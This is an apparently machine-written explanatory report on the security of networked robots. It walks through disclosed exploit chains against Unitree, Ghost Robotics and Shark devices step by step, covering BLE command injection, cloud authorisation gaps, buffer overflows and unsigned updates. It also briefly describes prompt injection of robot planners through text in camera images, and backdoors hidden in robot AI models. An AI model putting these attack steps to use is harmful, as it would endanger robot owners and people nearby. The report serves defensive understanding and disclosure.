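# Cybersecurity of networked robots: takeover by hackers, manipulated AI, and risks in public institutions

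## What is a networked robot, and what does it mean to compromise one?

A networked robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, moves under software control, and exchanges data with other computers while it works. Examples include robot dogs that inspect industrial plants, humanoids on trial in warehouses, and legged machines that armies send on reconnaissance. Cybersecurity for these robots means preventing unauthorised people from reading their data, changing their behaviour or disabling them. The field is young, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) dates the first experimental attacks on a remotely operated surgical robot to 2015. Only 15 of the roughly 130 sources in that survey report tests on a four-legged robot, while most of the others apply findings from cars, drones and factory arms.

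### The parts of a robot

The G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree, is a good example. It has 43 degrees of freedom, or separate joint movements. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an overview from CIIRC, an institute of the Czech Technical University, lists among the robot's equipment a depth camera, a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), four microphones, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The on-board computers run Linux, a general-purpose operating system, on top of firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's hardware.

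A robot usually runs dozens of programs. ROS 2, a widely used free toolkit, divides the work among small programs called nodes. One node reads the camera, another estimates the robot's balance, and another plans a route. Nodes exchange messages through DDS, a messaging system that works both within one computer and across a network. For this reason, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) calls robots "networks of networks" in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*. He took a G1 humanoid apart, watched its programs run, and found that those that set up the network and fetch updates start before any that move the body. Its version of ROS 2 had been out of support since May 2023. His employer, Alias Robotics, sells robot security, which is a reason to treat his stronger conclusions with care but less of a reason to doubt his inventory of the robot's software.

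An operator usually controls the robot through an app on a phone or tablet. The app may set the robot up over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range radio link, and then drive it over Wi-Fi. Many makers also run a vendor cloud, which is a set of servers that handle accounts and remote control. These servers also send the robot new software through a network, known as over-the-air updates, and receive telemetry, which is data on the robot's state and surroundings. A fleet is all the robots that one operator or maker manages through one system.

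Newer robots add AI models. A planner is a language or vision-language model that turns an instruction into steps, which ordinary control software carries out. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers, treats a VLA as both planner and movement policy. There may therefore be no written plan for anyone to inspect.

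A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can send data to it or read data from it. On an office computer, these are mostly network connections and sockets. A robot's attack surface also includes its cameras and microphones, because the robot acts on what they pick up and anyone nearby can supply that input.

### One command, from the phone to the motors

When a guard types "patrol the corridor" into a robot dog's app, several pieces of software handle the order before the robot moves, and each acts on what it receives from the one before. In security jargon, a component "trusts" a message if it acts on the message without further proof. Of the six robot dogs that Sabouri compares, Spot, made by the American firm Boston Dynamics, has the fullest public documentation. The main document, *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), is the company's own account, so it describes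 how the checks should work.

The order first crosses a radio link. Each Spot has its own Wi-Fi password. The app checks a certificate, a digital proof of identity from Boston Dynamics, to confirm that it has reached a real Spot. The guard then logs in, and the robot returns a token that only this robot accepts. A stranger who has only the Wi-Fi password can send traffic to the robot but can't drive it. If he also has the guard's account password, the robot can't distinguish him from the guard. An ordinary user account is enough to drive the robot, while reconfiguring it requires an administrator account.

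Some robots instead receive commands through the vendor's cloud and accept whatever arrives from its servers. An attacker who can send forged commands from those servers doesn't need anyone within radio range and could send them to the whole fleet at once.

If the robot has a planner, the planner turns the sentence into a list of steps: go through the door, turn left, walk to the far end, come back. It works from both the instruction and the camera images, but has no certificate to verify where an image's content came from, so text on a poster can change the plan. Researchers call this prompt injection, in which a model follows text hidden in the data it reads as if that text were an instruction.

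The steps are sent as messages between nodes, and by default ROS 2 does not verify who sent them. DDS can authenticate senders and encrypt messages, but according to the official ROS documentation, this protection stays off until someone switches it on, even when all the necessary files are in place. Even with protection switched on, a node with a faulty configuration still starts unprotected unless the operator has also chosen strict enforcement. On an unprotected robot, any computer that reaches the internal network could publish a different route, and the walking software would treat it as if it came from the planner.

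The LiDAR measures the corridor using reflected laser light, and the navigation software relies on those measurements. False laser pulses can make the robot detect a wall that isn't there, so that it stops or swerves. Sabouri cites an experiment on autonomous systems in which this attack worked 75% of the time with equipment anyone can buy.

*Robot Services*, a Boston Dynamics guide for programmers, describes what a device must do before it can send movement commands to the robot Spot. It must log in, synchronise clocks with the robot, take a lease (a claim to be the one in control), keep the emergency stop from triggering and switch on the motors. The guide recommends commands that expire quickly and that the device keeps resending, so that the robot halts if the app crashes. A single forged command of this kind would soon expire, so an intruder would have to keep control of the session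 to keep the robot moving.

The emergency stop is partly a network service. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, one or more chosen devices must check in at set intervals. If one misses its deadline or withdraws permission, the robot cuts motor power, either immediately or after stopping and sitting down. Because the robot relies on these signals, a false stop order could make it collapse immediately, and a false check-in could hide that the guard's tablet had stopped checking in. Since software version 3.3, Spot can also run without this service.

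Finally, the motors follow commands from the motion software, which is whatever version the latest update installed. An update is therefore the most powerful message the robot can receive. The G1 downloads updates over the network. On Spot, an administrator uploads the update file, and the robot checks the maker's digital signature before installing it. A forged update that passed this check would also replace the software that performs it.

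### Three kinds of harm, and a fourth

Security engineers classify damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, so a stranger who watches the patrol video violates it. Integrity means that nobody alters data or software without permission, so a forged route violates it. Availability means that the system works when its owner needs it, which it doesn't if someone jams the radio. To compromise a robot is to violate any of these, but some compromises are much more serious than others. An eavesdropper may get only telemetry. Remote code execution, which is running one's own program on another's machine without physical access, is far worse. Root access, which is full administrative control of a computer, is the worst, and an intruder who has it may no longer need to forge messages.

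A robot can also hurt someone. A 50 kg robot dog moving at 3 m/s has 225 joules of kinetic energy, which Sabouri compares to a 15 kg weight falling from 1.5 m. It must also correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second. Cutting the power, the usual remedy for a malfunctioning computer, can therefore increase the danger, because a legged robot that loses power in mid-stride falls, perhaps down a staircase with people on it.

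Sabouri adds that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a robot dog miss a step on stairs. This probably overstates the danger of a delay between the operator and the robot, because balancing normally runs on board, and the same survey gives 50 to 200 milliseconds as an acceptable delay for handheld control. The claim is more plausible for a delay inside the robot.

Gong and colleagues treat physical harm as a consequence of security failures, not safety as a fourth property to protect. This view is tidy, but it hides how a small security failure can cause serious physical harm. Losing a connection for two seconds is trivial for a web page but may be dangerous for a robot on a staircase.

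### How people record flaws, and what a record proves

A CVE is the public identifier for a disclosed security flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition doesn't mention safety. Makers often assign CVEs for their own products. If a maker declines to assign one to a publicly known flaw, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, another body in the programme decides whether to assign one.

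The CVE rules exclude some attacks that matter for robots. Radio jamming normally gets no CVE, and neither does plain physical access to a circuit board, unless the maker claimed to defend against it. Insecure factory settings do qualify. So a robot with no CVEs may still be easy to stop with a jammer, or nobody may have examined it.

CVSS is the standard 0 to 10 score for a flaw's severity. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* lists scores of 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or more as critical. Version 4.0 added safety metrics, SecurityWeek reported, but they are in the supplemental and environmental groups, which are separate from the base score. A reader who sees only the base score therefore can't tell whether the flaw could put someone in hospital.

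Reports of "hacked" robots are also easy to overinterpret, because they may describe a flaw, a demonstration or an attack. A flaw is a weakness in a product, whether or not anyone has exploited it. A demonstration shows that someone can exploit it, and is typically done by researchers on their own robot, as in the G1 study. An attack exploits a flaw in a robot without its owner's consent. Demonstrations vary in strength. Sabouri warns that many experiments with high success rates had fewer than 50 trials, and reads such rates as proof that an attack is feasible under good conditions. In *SoK*, a review of humanoid security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) knew of no major, publicly documented attack on a humanoid.

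### Who might do it

An attacker's options depend heavily on where they start. Someone nearby is within radio range and can often touch the robot. Sources disagree on how much this physical access matters. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less" because they work in hospitals and public venues where anyone can walk up to them. Sabouri's threat model assumes that nobody handles the robot while it is operating. Boston Dynamics designs its robots to resist attacks by someone who handles them briefly, but concedes that a thief with unlimited time might be able to reach the stored data.

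A remote criminal has an internet connection, a list of published flaws and some default passwords. Sabouri puts these attackers in the lowest of three capability tiers because they need hardly any knowledge of robotics. However, they need either an exposed robot or a weak account in the vendor's cloud to connect to.

An insider such as a disgruntled guard already has a valid login and knows where the robots charge at night. Sabouri's tiers have no separate category for insiders, which is a gap because most of the checks between the phone and the motors exist to keep out people without accounts.

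The supplier starts with more access than any of these. Boston Dynamics holds the keys that sign Spot's software, and it keeps a remote service connection, which it promises to use only with notice and the customer's consent. Customers can block that connection, but they still depend on the signing keys, and anyone who stole those could sign software as Boston Dynamics does. A state can gain any of these kinds of access, for example by recruiting an insider or pressuring a supplier. In Sabouri's top tier, state-sponsored groups have access to the supply chain or firmware and know in detail how the particular robot moves.

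The AI component is already inside the system and authorized to give orders, so a login check won't block its orders even when they are harmful. An outsider may redirect the AI through the images or sounds it receives. Someone may have planted a backdoor in it, meaning here a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. The model may also do something that nobody asked for.

### The seven-layer model

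Surve and colleagues offer a map for all these parts. They screened 530 papers on the security of humanoid and other social or service robots, kept 89, and found that the 39 kinds of attack in them clustered at seven boundaries inside the machine. The resulting model borrows its form from the seven-layer OSI model of computer networking. (They also use it to score three real robots.)

| Layer | What it holds | Its part in the patrol |
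|---|---|---|
| Social interface | Speech, gestures, recognition of people | The guard could give the order aloud |
| Application | Task scripts, app connections, updates | The order arrives from the phone |
| Decision-making | Planning and reasoning, including AI models | The sentence becomes a route |
| Middleware | ROS 2, DDS | The route passes between nodes |
| Data processing | Balance estimates, real-time control loops | The robot stays upright |
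| Sensing and perception | Cameras, LiDAR, motion sensors | The robot detects walls and people |
| Physical | Motors, frame, power, circuit boards | The legs move |

Damage to one layer can spread to the others. In one of the review's examples, an attacker overwrites firmware through a maintenance connector on the circuit board. The robot's estimate of its position and balance then drifts, and the decision-making software makes bad choices based on that estimate, without a second break-in. This is hard to catch in time because walking and handling objects often depend on control cycles shorter than 10 milliseconds. An alarm that takes a few seconds is acceptable in an office network, but in a robot it comes too late to prevent a fall and can only help explain it afterwards.

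Mayoral-Vilches argues that the model is premature because it rests mostly on studies of isolated weaknesses. He adds that no abstract model would have predicted the backdoors and login bypasses found in hands-on work on factory robots. He has a commercial interest in such work, but his point about the evidence is fair, and Surve and colleagues themselves complain that few studies follow an attack across more than one layer.

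The seven-layer model also covers little outside the robot. It places updates in the application layer, but the vendor cloud that sends them appears only in a separate diagram of the robot's surroundings. Gong and colleagues use four categories instead: the AI model, the robot's body, the supporting ecosystem of clouds and suppliers, and the effects on society. They classify each risk by where it enters, so a tampered software package counts as a supply problem even if it makes the robot walk into somebody. Their categories are more useful for questions about suppliers and states, though the seven-layer model is better for tracing a fault inside one machine.

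## How do outsiders take control of a robot?

To control a robot, an outsider must get some part of it to act on their messages. Researchers have done this through four routes: the radio used to set up the robot, the local network it shares with the operator's app, the vendor's cloud, and the update channel. Most of these robots used encryption, but it didn't protect them because it only hid the contents of messages or proved that the sender held a valid key. It didn't check whether the sender was authorized to command that particular robot. Everything described here is a researcher's finding or demonstration, not a criminal attack.

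### The setup radio

To connect a new robot to the building's Wi-Fi, the owner's phone sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE). The robot is then accepting commands from a phone it has never connected to before, so it needs some evidence that the phone belongs to the owner. For example, the maker could require the user to press a button on the robot or enter a code from the packaging.

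On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that practically anyone could take control of four Unitree models: the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The attack became known as UniPwn. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

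Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) lists three weaknesses that UniPwn combined. The robots encrypted their setup messages with built-in keys, which Makris had posted on X that July. The login check required only one fixed word. The robot also inserted the Wi-Fi name and password into a system command without checking them, so an attacker could hide commands in those fields and the robot would run them as root. Engineers call this command injection.

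Together, the weaknesses gave root access to anyone within BLE range. The command injection matters mainly because strangers can log in, and without it they could only change the Wi-Fi network. Hackaday counts four CVEs for the whole chain. The one for the command injection scores 7.3 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute. This score covers a single flaw and needn't reflect what the whole chain can do, which may be why it seems low for a complete takeover by a passer-by. According to INCIBE, four such different machines were all vulnerable because all Unitree firmware derives from the same codebase.

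The published demonstration only rebooted the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also plant a program that starts up with the robot, steals its data and blocks new firmware without the owner knowing. The owner of an infected robot therefore couldn't rely on an update to remove the program.

Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May. They made little progress and went public after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon, as Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) also reported. In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off, though he said that securing a robot properly required hacking it yourself. INCIBE lists the command injection in firmware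 up to 1.1.8 on the dogs and 1.4.4 on the humanoids, so later versions presumably fix it.

### UniBLEed: a better lock, and a server that handed out the keys

Eleven months later, on 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a second Bluetooth takeover, UniBLEed. It affects the G1 EDU, the version of the humanoid sold for research and teaching. The Russian magazine Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) lists firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 as vulnerable. That range begins where UniPwn's ends, which suggests that Laflamme broke the login that replaced the one UniPwn exploited.

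The new login was a real improvement, because an attacker now needed the key of the particular robot. Laflamme spent about three months on the robot, and his route to root access, as Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, describes it, went through five steps:

1. The robot answered any nearby device over BLE, without pairing, and sent it the robot's key in encrypted form. Only Unitree's servers could decrypt it.
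2. Unitree's cloud decrypted the key for anyone with a free account. It never checked whether the account owned that robot.
3. With the key, Laflamme logged in to the robot over BLE and made it join a Wi-Fi network that he controlled.
4. Through that network he used a separate flaw, CVE-2026-76639, to find out where the robot's BLE software sat in memory. The robot randomises these locations to make attacks harder.
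5. He then sent the BLE software more data than it had set aside room for. This is a buffer overflow, in which the excess spills into neighbouring memory, and here it made the software run a command as root.

The important mistake is in step 2. Only Unitree could decrypt the key, so the company had assumed it was safe to hand out in encrypted form. But its own server then decrypted the key for strangers.

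An attacker with root access controls the computer that runs the robot's camera, speakers and motors, which Laflamme calls the Locomotion PC. He says the attacker could spy through the camera and microphones, or switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg).

Some reports described the attack more broadly than the evidence supported. Paganini describes an attack on any G1 within Bluetooth range, but The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that Unitree sells the G1 and G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody had confirmed the flaws on other Unitree robots. Laflamme reproduced them on four G1 EDUs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the record for the Bluetooth chain, describes an attacker without credentials, but the published version of the attack required a Unitree account, which anyone could open.

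Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, before Laflamme published. This breaks the chain as he demonstrated it, because an attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The server can't revoke keys it has already issued, so the robots also needed new firmware. On 28 August The Hacker News could find no confirmed fixed version. Unitree then released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, according to *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) from the trade site Modern Robotics & A.I. The release reportedly blocks the chain, but Laflamme hasn't checked it himself. G1 EDU owners should therefore install it but not assume that it fixes the problem.

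Unitree had stopped answering Makris and Finisterre, but it paid Laflamme a $5,000 bounty for the two flaws. Paganini reports that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

### How a robot worm would spread

The researchers called both attacks wormable, meaning that a worm could in principle use them to spread from robot to robot without anyone clicking on anything. An infected robot would scan for others within Bluetooth Low Energy range, run the same attack on each one it found, and install a copy of the worm, which would then start scanning too.

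However, the two attacks would have spread differently. With UniPwn, an infected robot needed only public information to attack another, because the keys were built in. Four models had the same weakness, so an infected robot dog could in principle have attacked a humanoid, even without an internet connection. The only remedy was to update or isolate every robot. With UniBLEed, an infected robot needed a new key for each victim, and in the published version it got the key from Unitree's cloud. Because Unitree controlled that server, one change to it stopped the worm everywhere.

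There is little evidence of these attacks spreading from robot to robot. Makris and Finisterre said UniPwn made this possible, but their published demonstration only rebooted a robot. Laflamme did test spreading, with two G1s in one room. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) extrapolates from that one hop when it describes UniBLEed as passing from one G1 to the next "indefinitely". A test with two robots can show that the attack runs without a human, but not how often it fails or what happens when several infected robots attack the same neighbour at once.

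A worm also needs enough targets, because it keeps growing only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot comes within range of five others, that 40% of those run vulnerable firmware and that the attack works half the time. Each robot then infects 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 other, which is exactly the threshold. If the owners update half the vulnerable machines, the figure drops to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* similarly argues that UniPwn's spread in the real world would depend on how owners configure, patch and use their robots.

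Bluetooth's short range also limits how far a worm can spread. Robots in a warehouse or a university lab usually stay near the same other robots, so a worm could infect the whole room and then run out of targets. It would reach another building only if someone moved an infected robot there or a passing delivery robot carried it. A hire company that sends robots to a different event each week would probably be at greater risk than a factory that never moves them.

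The severity score does not reflect any of this. VulnCheck, the firm that issued the CVE number, rates the Bluetooth chain at 7.7 in its advisory, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, and records no effect on other systems.

### The local network and the operator's app

A robot on Wi-Fi should check who sent each command it receives over the local network, even if the command seems to come from the operator's app or one of the robot's own programs. Makers often skip this check because they assume that anyone on the network belongs there.

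The flaw that Laflamme reused in step 4 of UniBLEed is also enough on its own for someone on the robot's network to take complete control. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes a chain of three weaknesses. A gateway that passes messages from the network to DDS required no login. The robot stored a key in a file that any program on it could read. The robot's chatbot, which accepts documents as background knowledge, didn't check their file names. This last flaw, called path traversal, let an attacker save a file outside the intended folder, in a place from which the robot runs programs as root.

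CVE-2026-76639 has a severity score of 8.7, one point higher than the Bluetooth exploit chain that gave UniBLEed its name, because it is easier to exploit. The attacker must first be on the same network as the robot, but if a lab connects the robot to its guest Wi-Fi, any guest has that access. To fix the flaw properly, the gateway must require a login and check file names. Until then, owners can keep the robot on a separate network.

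In October 2025, Laflamme and a researcher called Ruikai had found a similar vulnerability in Unitree's Go2 robot dog. According to *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026), the Go2 lets users program simple routines and assign them to buttons on the handheld controller. On firmware 1.1.7, the robot accepted these routines from unauthenticated DDS messages and ran any code in them as root. Even after a restart, the code ran again whenever the operator pressed the assigned button.

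Unitree asked the researchers to try version 1.1.11, which blocked the attack by hiding the message channels it had used. The same day, they reached the same code by altering the routines stored in the Android app, because the robot still ran routines without checking them.

The company released version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 to fix the altered-routine attack (CVE-2026-27510), and it began to vet routines that users upload to its marketplace. Laflamme expects the flaw in the DDS messages (CVE-2026-27509) to stay in the EDU version because of that version's purpose. A university that buys the EDU model for its openness therefore also gets the flaw, and has to protect the network around the robot.

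### The Vision 60 and its emergency stop

The Vision 60, a rugged robot dog made by Ghost Robotics, matters more than a laboratory humanoid because armed forces and security teams use it. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (October 2025) describes three flaws in version 0.27.2 of the robot. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (July 2026) describes three more in version 5.5.0 of the control app.

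| Flaw | What was missing | Where the attacker starts | What he gains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-41108 | Encryption and a sender check on the control link | Wi-Fi or the mobile network | Full control, by posing as the operator's tablet | 9.2 |
| CVE-2025-41109 | A login on the robot's physical ports | Beside the robot | The internal network and its data | 8.7 |
| CVE-2025-41110 | Safe storage of passwords, which the app contained | A copy of the app, then the robot's Wi-Fi | All data and full control | 7.0 |
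| CVE-2026-12989 | A login on the administration page | The robot's Wi-Fi | Cameras, movement, sensors, emergency stop | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-12990 | A check on extra sessions | The robot's Wi-Fi, while the operator is connected | Video and partial control, unnoticed | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-12991 | Proof that messages are genuine | The local network | The operator's connection, which he can't get back | 8.7 |

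The control-link flaw, CVE-2025-41108, is the most serious, because the robot accepts commands over the 4G mobile network as well as Wi-Fi. An attacker who has recorded traffic between the tablet and the robot can copy its format and send any valid command from another computer. The format is based on MAVLink, a public standard for controlling drones, so the attacker has little to work out.

GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-41108* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists two severity scores for this flaw. INCIBE gives it 9.2 and the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 9.8, under different versions of CVSS. The optional safety field is blank, although the flaw lets an outsider steer a heavy machine among people. INCIBE also seems to have swapped two entries. It rates the flaw in the physical ports as exploitable from a nearby network, and the one involving passwords in the app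 as requiring physical access to the robot.

Two of the July flaws affect the emergency stop. One lets anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi trigger it through the administration page, and a legged robot that stops abruptly may fall. The other, CVE-2026-12991, is arguably worse. An attacker who gets between the operator and the robot can cut the operator off and keep him from regaining control. If the operator's only stop button is in the app, he has presumably lost that too. This is a good reason to have a stop that doesn't depend on the network, such as a switch on the robot's body or a separate radio.

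INCIBE reported no fix for either set of flaws. On 4 December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. repeated this for the July flaws. Ghost Robotics may have supplied corrected software privately to particular customers, and the two advisories cover different software, so some Vision 60s now in use may not have all six flaws. But a buyer can't assume that any of them has been fixed, and should ask the company for a written answer on each. The repairs would be conventional: encrypting the control link, requiring a login on every interface, giving each robot its own passwords, and refusing a second controller unless the first operator agrees.

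### The vendor cloud

When an operator controls a robot through the vendor cloud, a server called a message broker passes each command to the right machine. The broker has to check who is connecting (authentication) and which robots that person or device may command (authorisation).

SharkNinja, an American maker of household appliances, authenticated its Shark robot vacuums correctly but failed to restrict what each one was authorised to do. Each vacuum holds a certificate that identifies it to a message broker on Amazon's cloud. The rules attached to that certificate should have limited it to messages about that one vacuum. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 extracted the certificate from a vacuum he had bought and found that the broker let him read messages from other Shark vacuums and send them commands. Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester quoted in *Security vulnerability found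 in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), calls this a classic confusion of authentication with authorisation.

The commands ran as root. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026), this exposed the live camera, the steering, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password, which the vacuum stored unencrypted. Tokay0 needed physical access only to his own vacuum, which he opened with a screwdriver. He wouldn't have needed a worm to reach the others, since the broker would have delivered his commands directly. However, Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and a certificate from one region worked only in that region.

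Only some vacuums could serve as the attacker's starting point. Tokay0 demonstrated the takeover on a different model, which he had bought as a target and which had a properly restricted certificate. It still obeyed commands sent through the broker with the other vacuum's certificate. Tokay0 infers that SharkNinja had corrected the certificates on newer machines without replacing the old ones. If so, the correction protected nobody, because an attacker with a single old certificate could still command the new machines.

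In his headline, Tokay0 wrote of millions of vacuums. During 24 hours in one region he counted 1,517,605 different serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices, or 44%, sent a reply that he takes as a sign that a vacuum runs such commands. That supports the claim that the flaw reached far beyond a few models. He took over only machines that he owned, so the count doesn't show that anyone compromised 673,816 vacuums. The other 56% were not necessarily safe, because a vacuum that was idle or switched off that day might not have replied. He thinks the true number is higher, which is likely for the world as a whole because he watched only one region for one day.

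The accounts differ on how he got the replies. According to The Hacker News, he watched passing traffic, while Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that the vacuums answered a command probe. If he sent probes, he contacted strangers' machines, but the count would also be better evidence, because a reply to his own probe shows more than a reply to somebody else's message.

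SharkNinja only had to narrow the rules on its own cloud account, with no new firmware and no action from owners. Amazon's auditing tool flags this kind of over-broad rule as critical, yet the repair took more than four months. Tokay0 contacted the company on 1 March 2026 and sent details on 11 March. On 3 July SharkNinja promised to give him a completion date by 10 July but didn't, and he published the following Monday. He records the flaw as patched on 20 July, and the next day SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" it.

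Tom's Hardware compares the case with one from February 2026, in which a similar flaw exposed about 6,700 Romo vacuums made by the drone maker DJI. DJI fixed it within weeks and paid the researcher $30,000. In UniBLEed, Unitree's server likewise identified the logged-in user but didn't check whether the robot belonged to that user. At a December 2025 congress of the German hacker association CCC, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented another flaw in Unitree's cloud, in the service that manages the robots, and reported that it let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

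Cloud flaws therefore can affect the most robots of any flaws in this section, but they are also the easiest to fix. A maker can fix one for every robot in an afternoon, including robots whose owners never install updates. Customers depend almost entirely on the maker to do this, because they can't see or change the broker's rules.

### The update channel

Before installing an update, the robot should check that the file came from the manufacturer and that nobody has changed it since. Unitree's robots encrypt their updates, but this encryption does not confirm either point.

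Encryption controls who can read a file. In the simplest kind, the same key locks and unlocks the file. A robot must contain that key to open its updates, so anyone who takes a robot apart may find the key. That person can then unlock an update, change it and lock it again, and the robot can't detect the change.

A digital signature controls who can produce an update the robot will accept. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the update and signs it with a private key that never leaves the company. The robot holds only the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one, so an intruder who copies the robot's entire memory still can't sign an update. If someone changes the file, its fingerprint no longer matches the signature and the robot rejects it. A maker may also encrypt its updates to hide its designs from competitors, but encryption doesn't replace the signature.

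According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry published in the US National Vulnerability Database on 27 February, Unitree protected its update encryption with key material that an attacker can obtain. The attacker could alter an update, and the robot would accept it as genuine. According to the entry, the flaw affects every product Unitree was selling on 26 February. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) classifies the flaw as a built-in key and gives it a severity score of 7.8. Neither record names a corrected version. NVD's list of affected products covers only variants of the Go1 and Go2 robot dogs, so a G1 owner who searches by model could easily miss the entry.

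An attacker who has altered an update still has to get it onto the robot. When the record appeared, there was no publicly known way to do this without the owner's knowledge. For now, the flaw is most useful to someone who physically has the robot, such as a thief, a repairer or a dishonest reseller, or to someone who has already broken in another way and wants to keep access.

Hackaday's *Unitree GO-M8018-6 Motor Reverse Engineering* (2026) describes a harmless example at a smaller scale. The Go2's motors run their own firmware, which Unitree had encrypted. Thomas Flayols connected to a motor's circuit board, recovered the key and wrote replacement firmware to make the motors useful for other projects. His work shows that an attacker with physical access might be able to change a robot below the level of its main computer, where a clean reinstallation of the main software may not remove the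 change.

Flaws in robots from the Chinese company Ecovacs show how attackers could deliver a manipulated update. According to GCVE (2025), the company's vacuums and lawnmowers didn't properly verify the certificate of the server they connected to, so someone who intercepted the connection could pose as the server and possibly alter updates. In a separate advisory, *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reports that several Ecovacs models used a built-in key and installed updates without an integrity check. CISA rates the severity of this combination at 8.6 and warns that attackers could send malicious updates. The advisory also lists corrected versions for each model, which the records for CVE-2026-1442 don't.

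Even if a robot accepts only signed updates, an attacker could install an old one, whose signature is still valid, and exploit a flaw that a later update fixed. Laflamme and Ruikai installed the older 1.1.7 firmware on their own Go2 to study it, using tools from a hobbyist community. To stop a stranger from doing the same, the robot has to check the version number as well as the signature and refuse any version older than the one installed.

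## How common are these flaws, and have attackers used them?

Researchers choose which robots to examine, and they seldom publish a report when they find nothing. Individual cases such as UniPwn therefore can't show how common serious flaws are. The broadest attempt to count them is a public database of disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched it on 2 December 2026 with help from the security firm VicOne, as Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. Researchers from VicOne's laboratory also organise the community's hacking village, according to CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests. VicOne sells security to robot makers, so it benefits if the numbers look alarming.

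### What the database can and can't show

The group's first analysis uses data up to 16 November 2026. It found that attackers could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 require someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably require an account or a program already on the machine.

Those figures include drones and AI software. For robots alone, 167 of the 255 records (65.5%) describe a flaw that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group confirmed fixes for 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. Makers may have sent fixes for some of the other 128 privately to customers, so the true share with fixes is probably somewhat higher.

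The 65.5% figure is a share of known flaws, not the share of robots that a stranger can take over. Suppose that 100 robot models are on sale. Researchers examine ten, find flaws in five and publish 30 records, 20 of them for flaws that can be exploited without a login. Two thirds of the records would then describe a flaw open to strangers, but at most five models would be known to have one, and the other 90 would be unexamined. Records also cover very different numbers of machines. The single record for Unitree's update flaw covers every product the company was selling, while six records cover only the Vision 60.

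The number of records also depends on how hard people search. The German router maker Fritz! ran AI models over its own operating system and got about 5,000 findings. invidis' *Found, but not fixed* (2026) argues that this number mainly measures the effort of the search. The article cites a comparison in which three AI models agreed on only one of 121 results. Human reviewers then cut the share rated high or critical from 45% to 26%.

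The number of flaws recorded for a robot maker can also depend on how much attention researchers give it. Radical Notion's *mobile-industrial-robotics Vulnerabilities* lists seven CVEs since 2020 for MiR, which makes mobile robots for transporting goods. Alias Robotics disclosed at least two of them, GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) and *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), and ran a disclosure campaign called "The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs". If Alias had chosen another company, MiR's list might be shorter without its robots being any safer.

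Other flaws never get a CVE. Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) presented an earlier catalogue meant to fill this gap in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*. According to a forum post about it with nearly the same title, the catalogue was needed because many robot flaws were missing from both the CVE list and the US national database. To estimate how common flaws are, researchers would have to test a random sample of robot models with equal effort and publish the results even for models that passed.

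### Nine years of IOActive's tests

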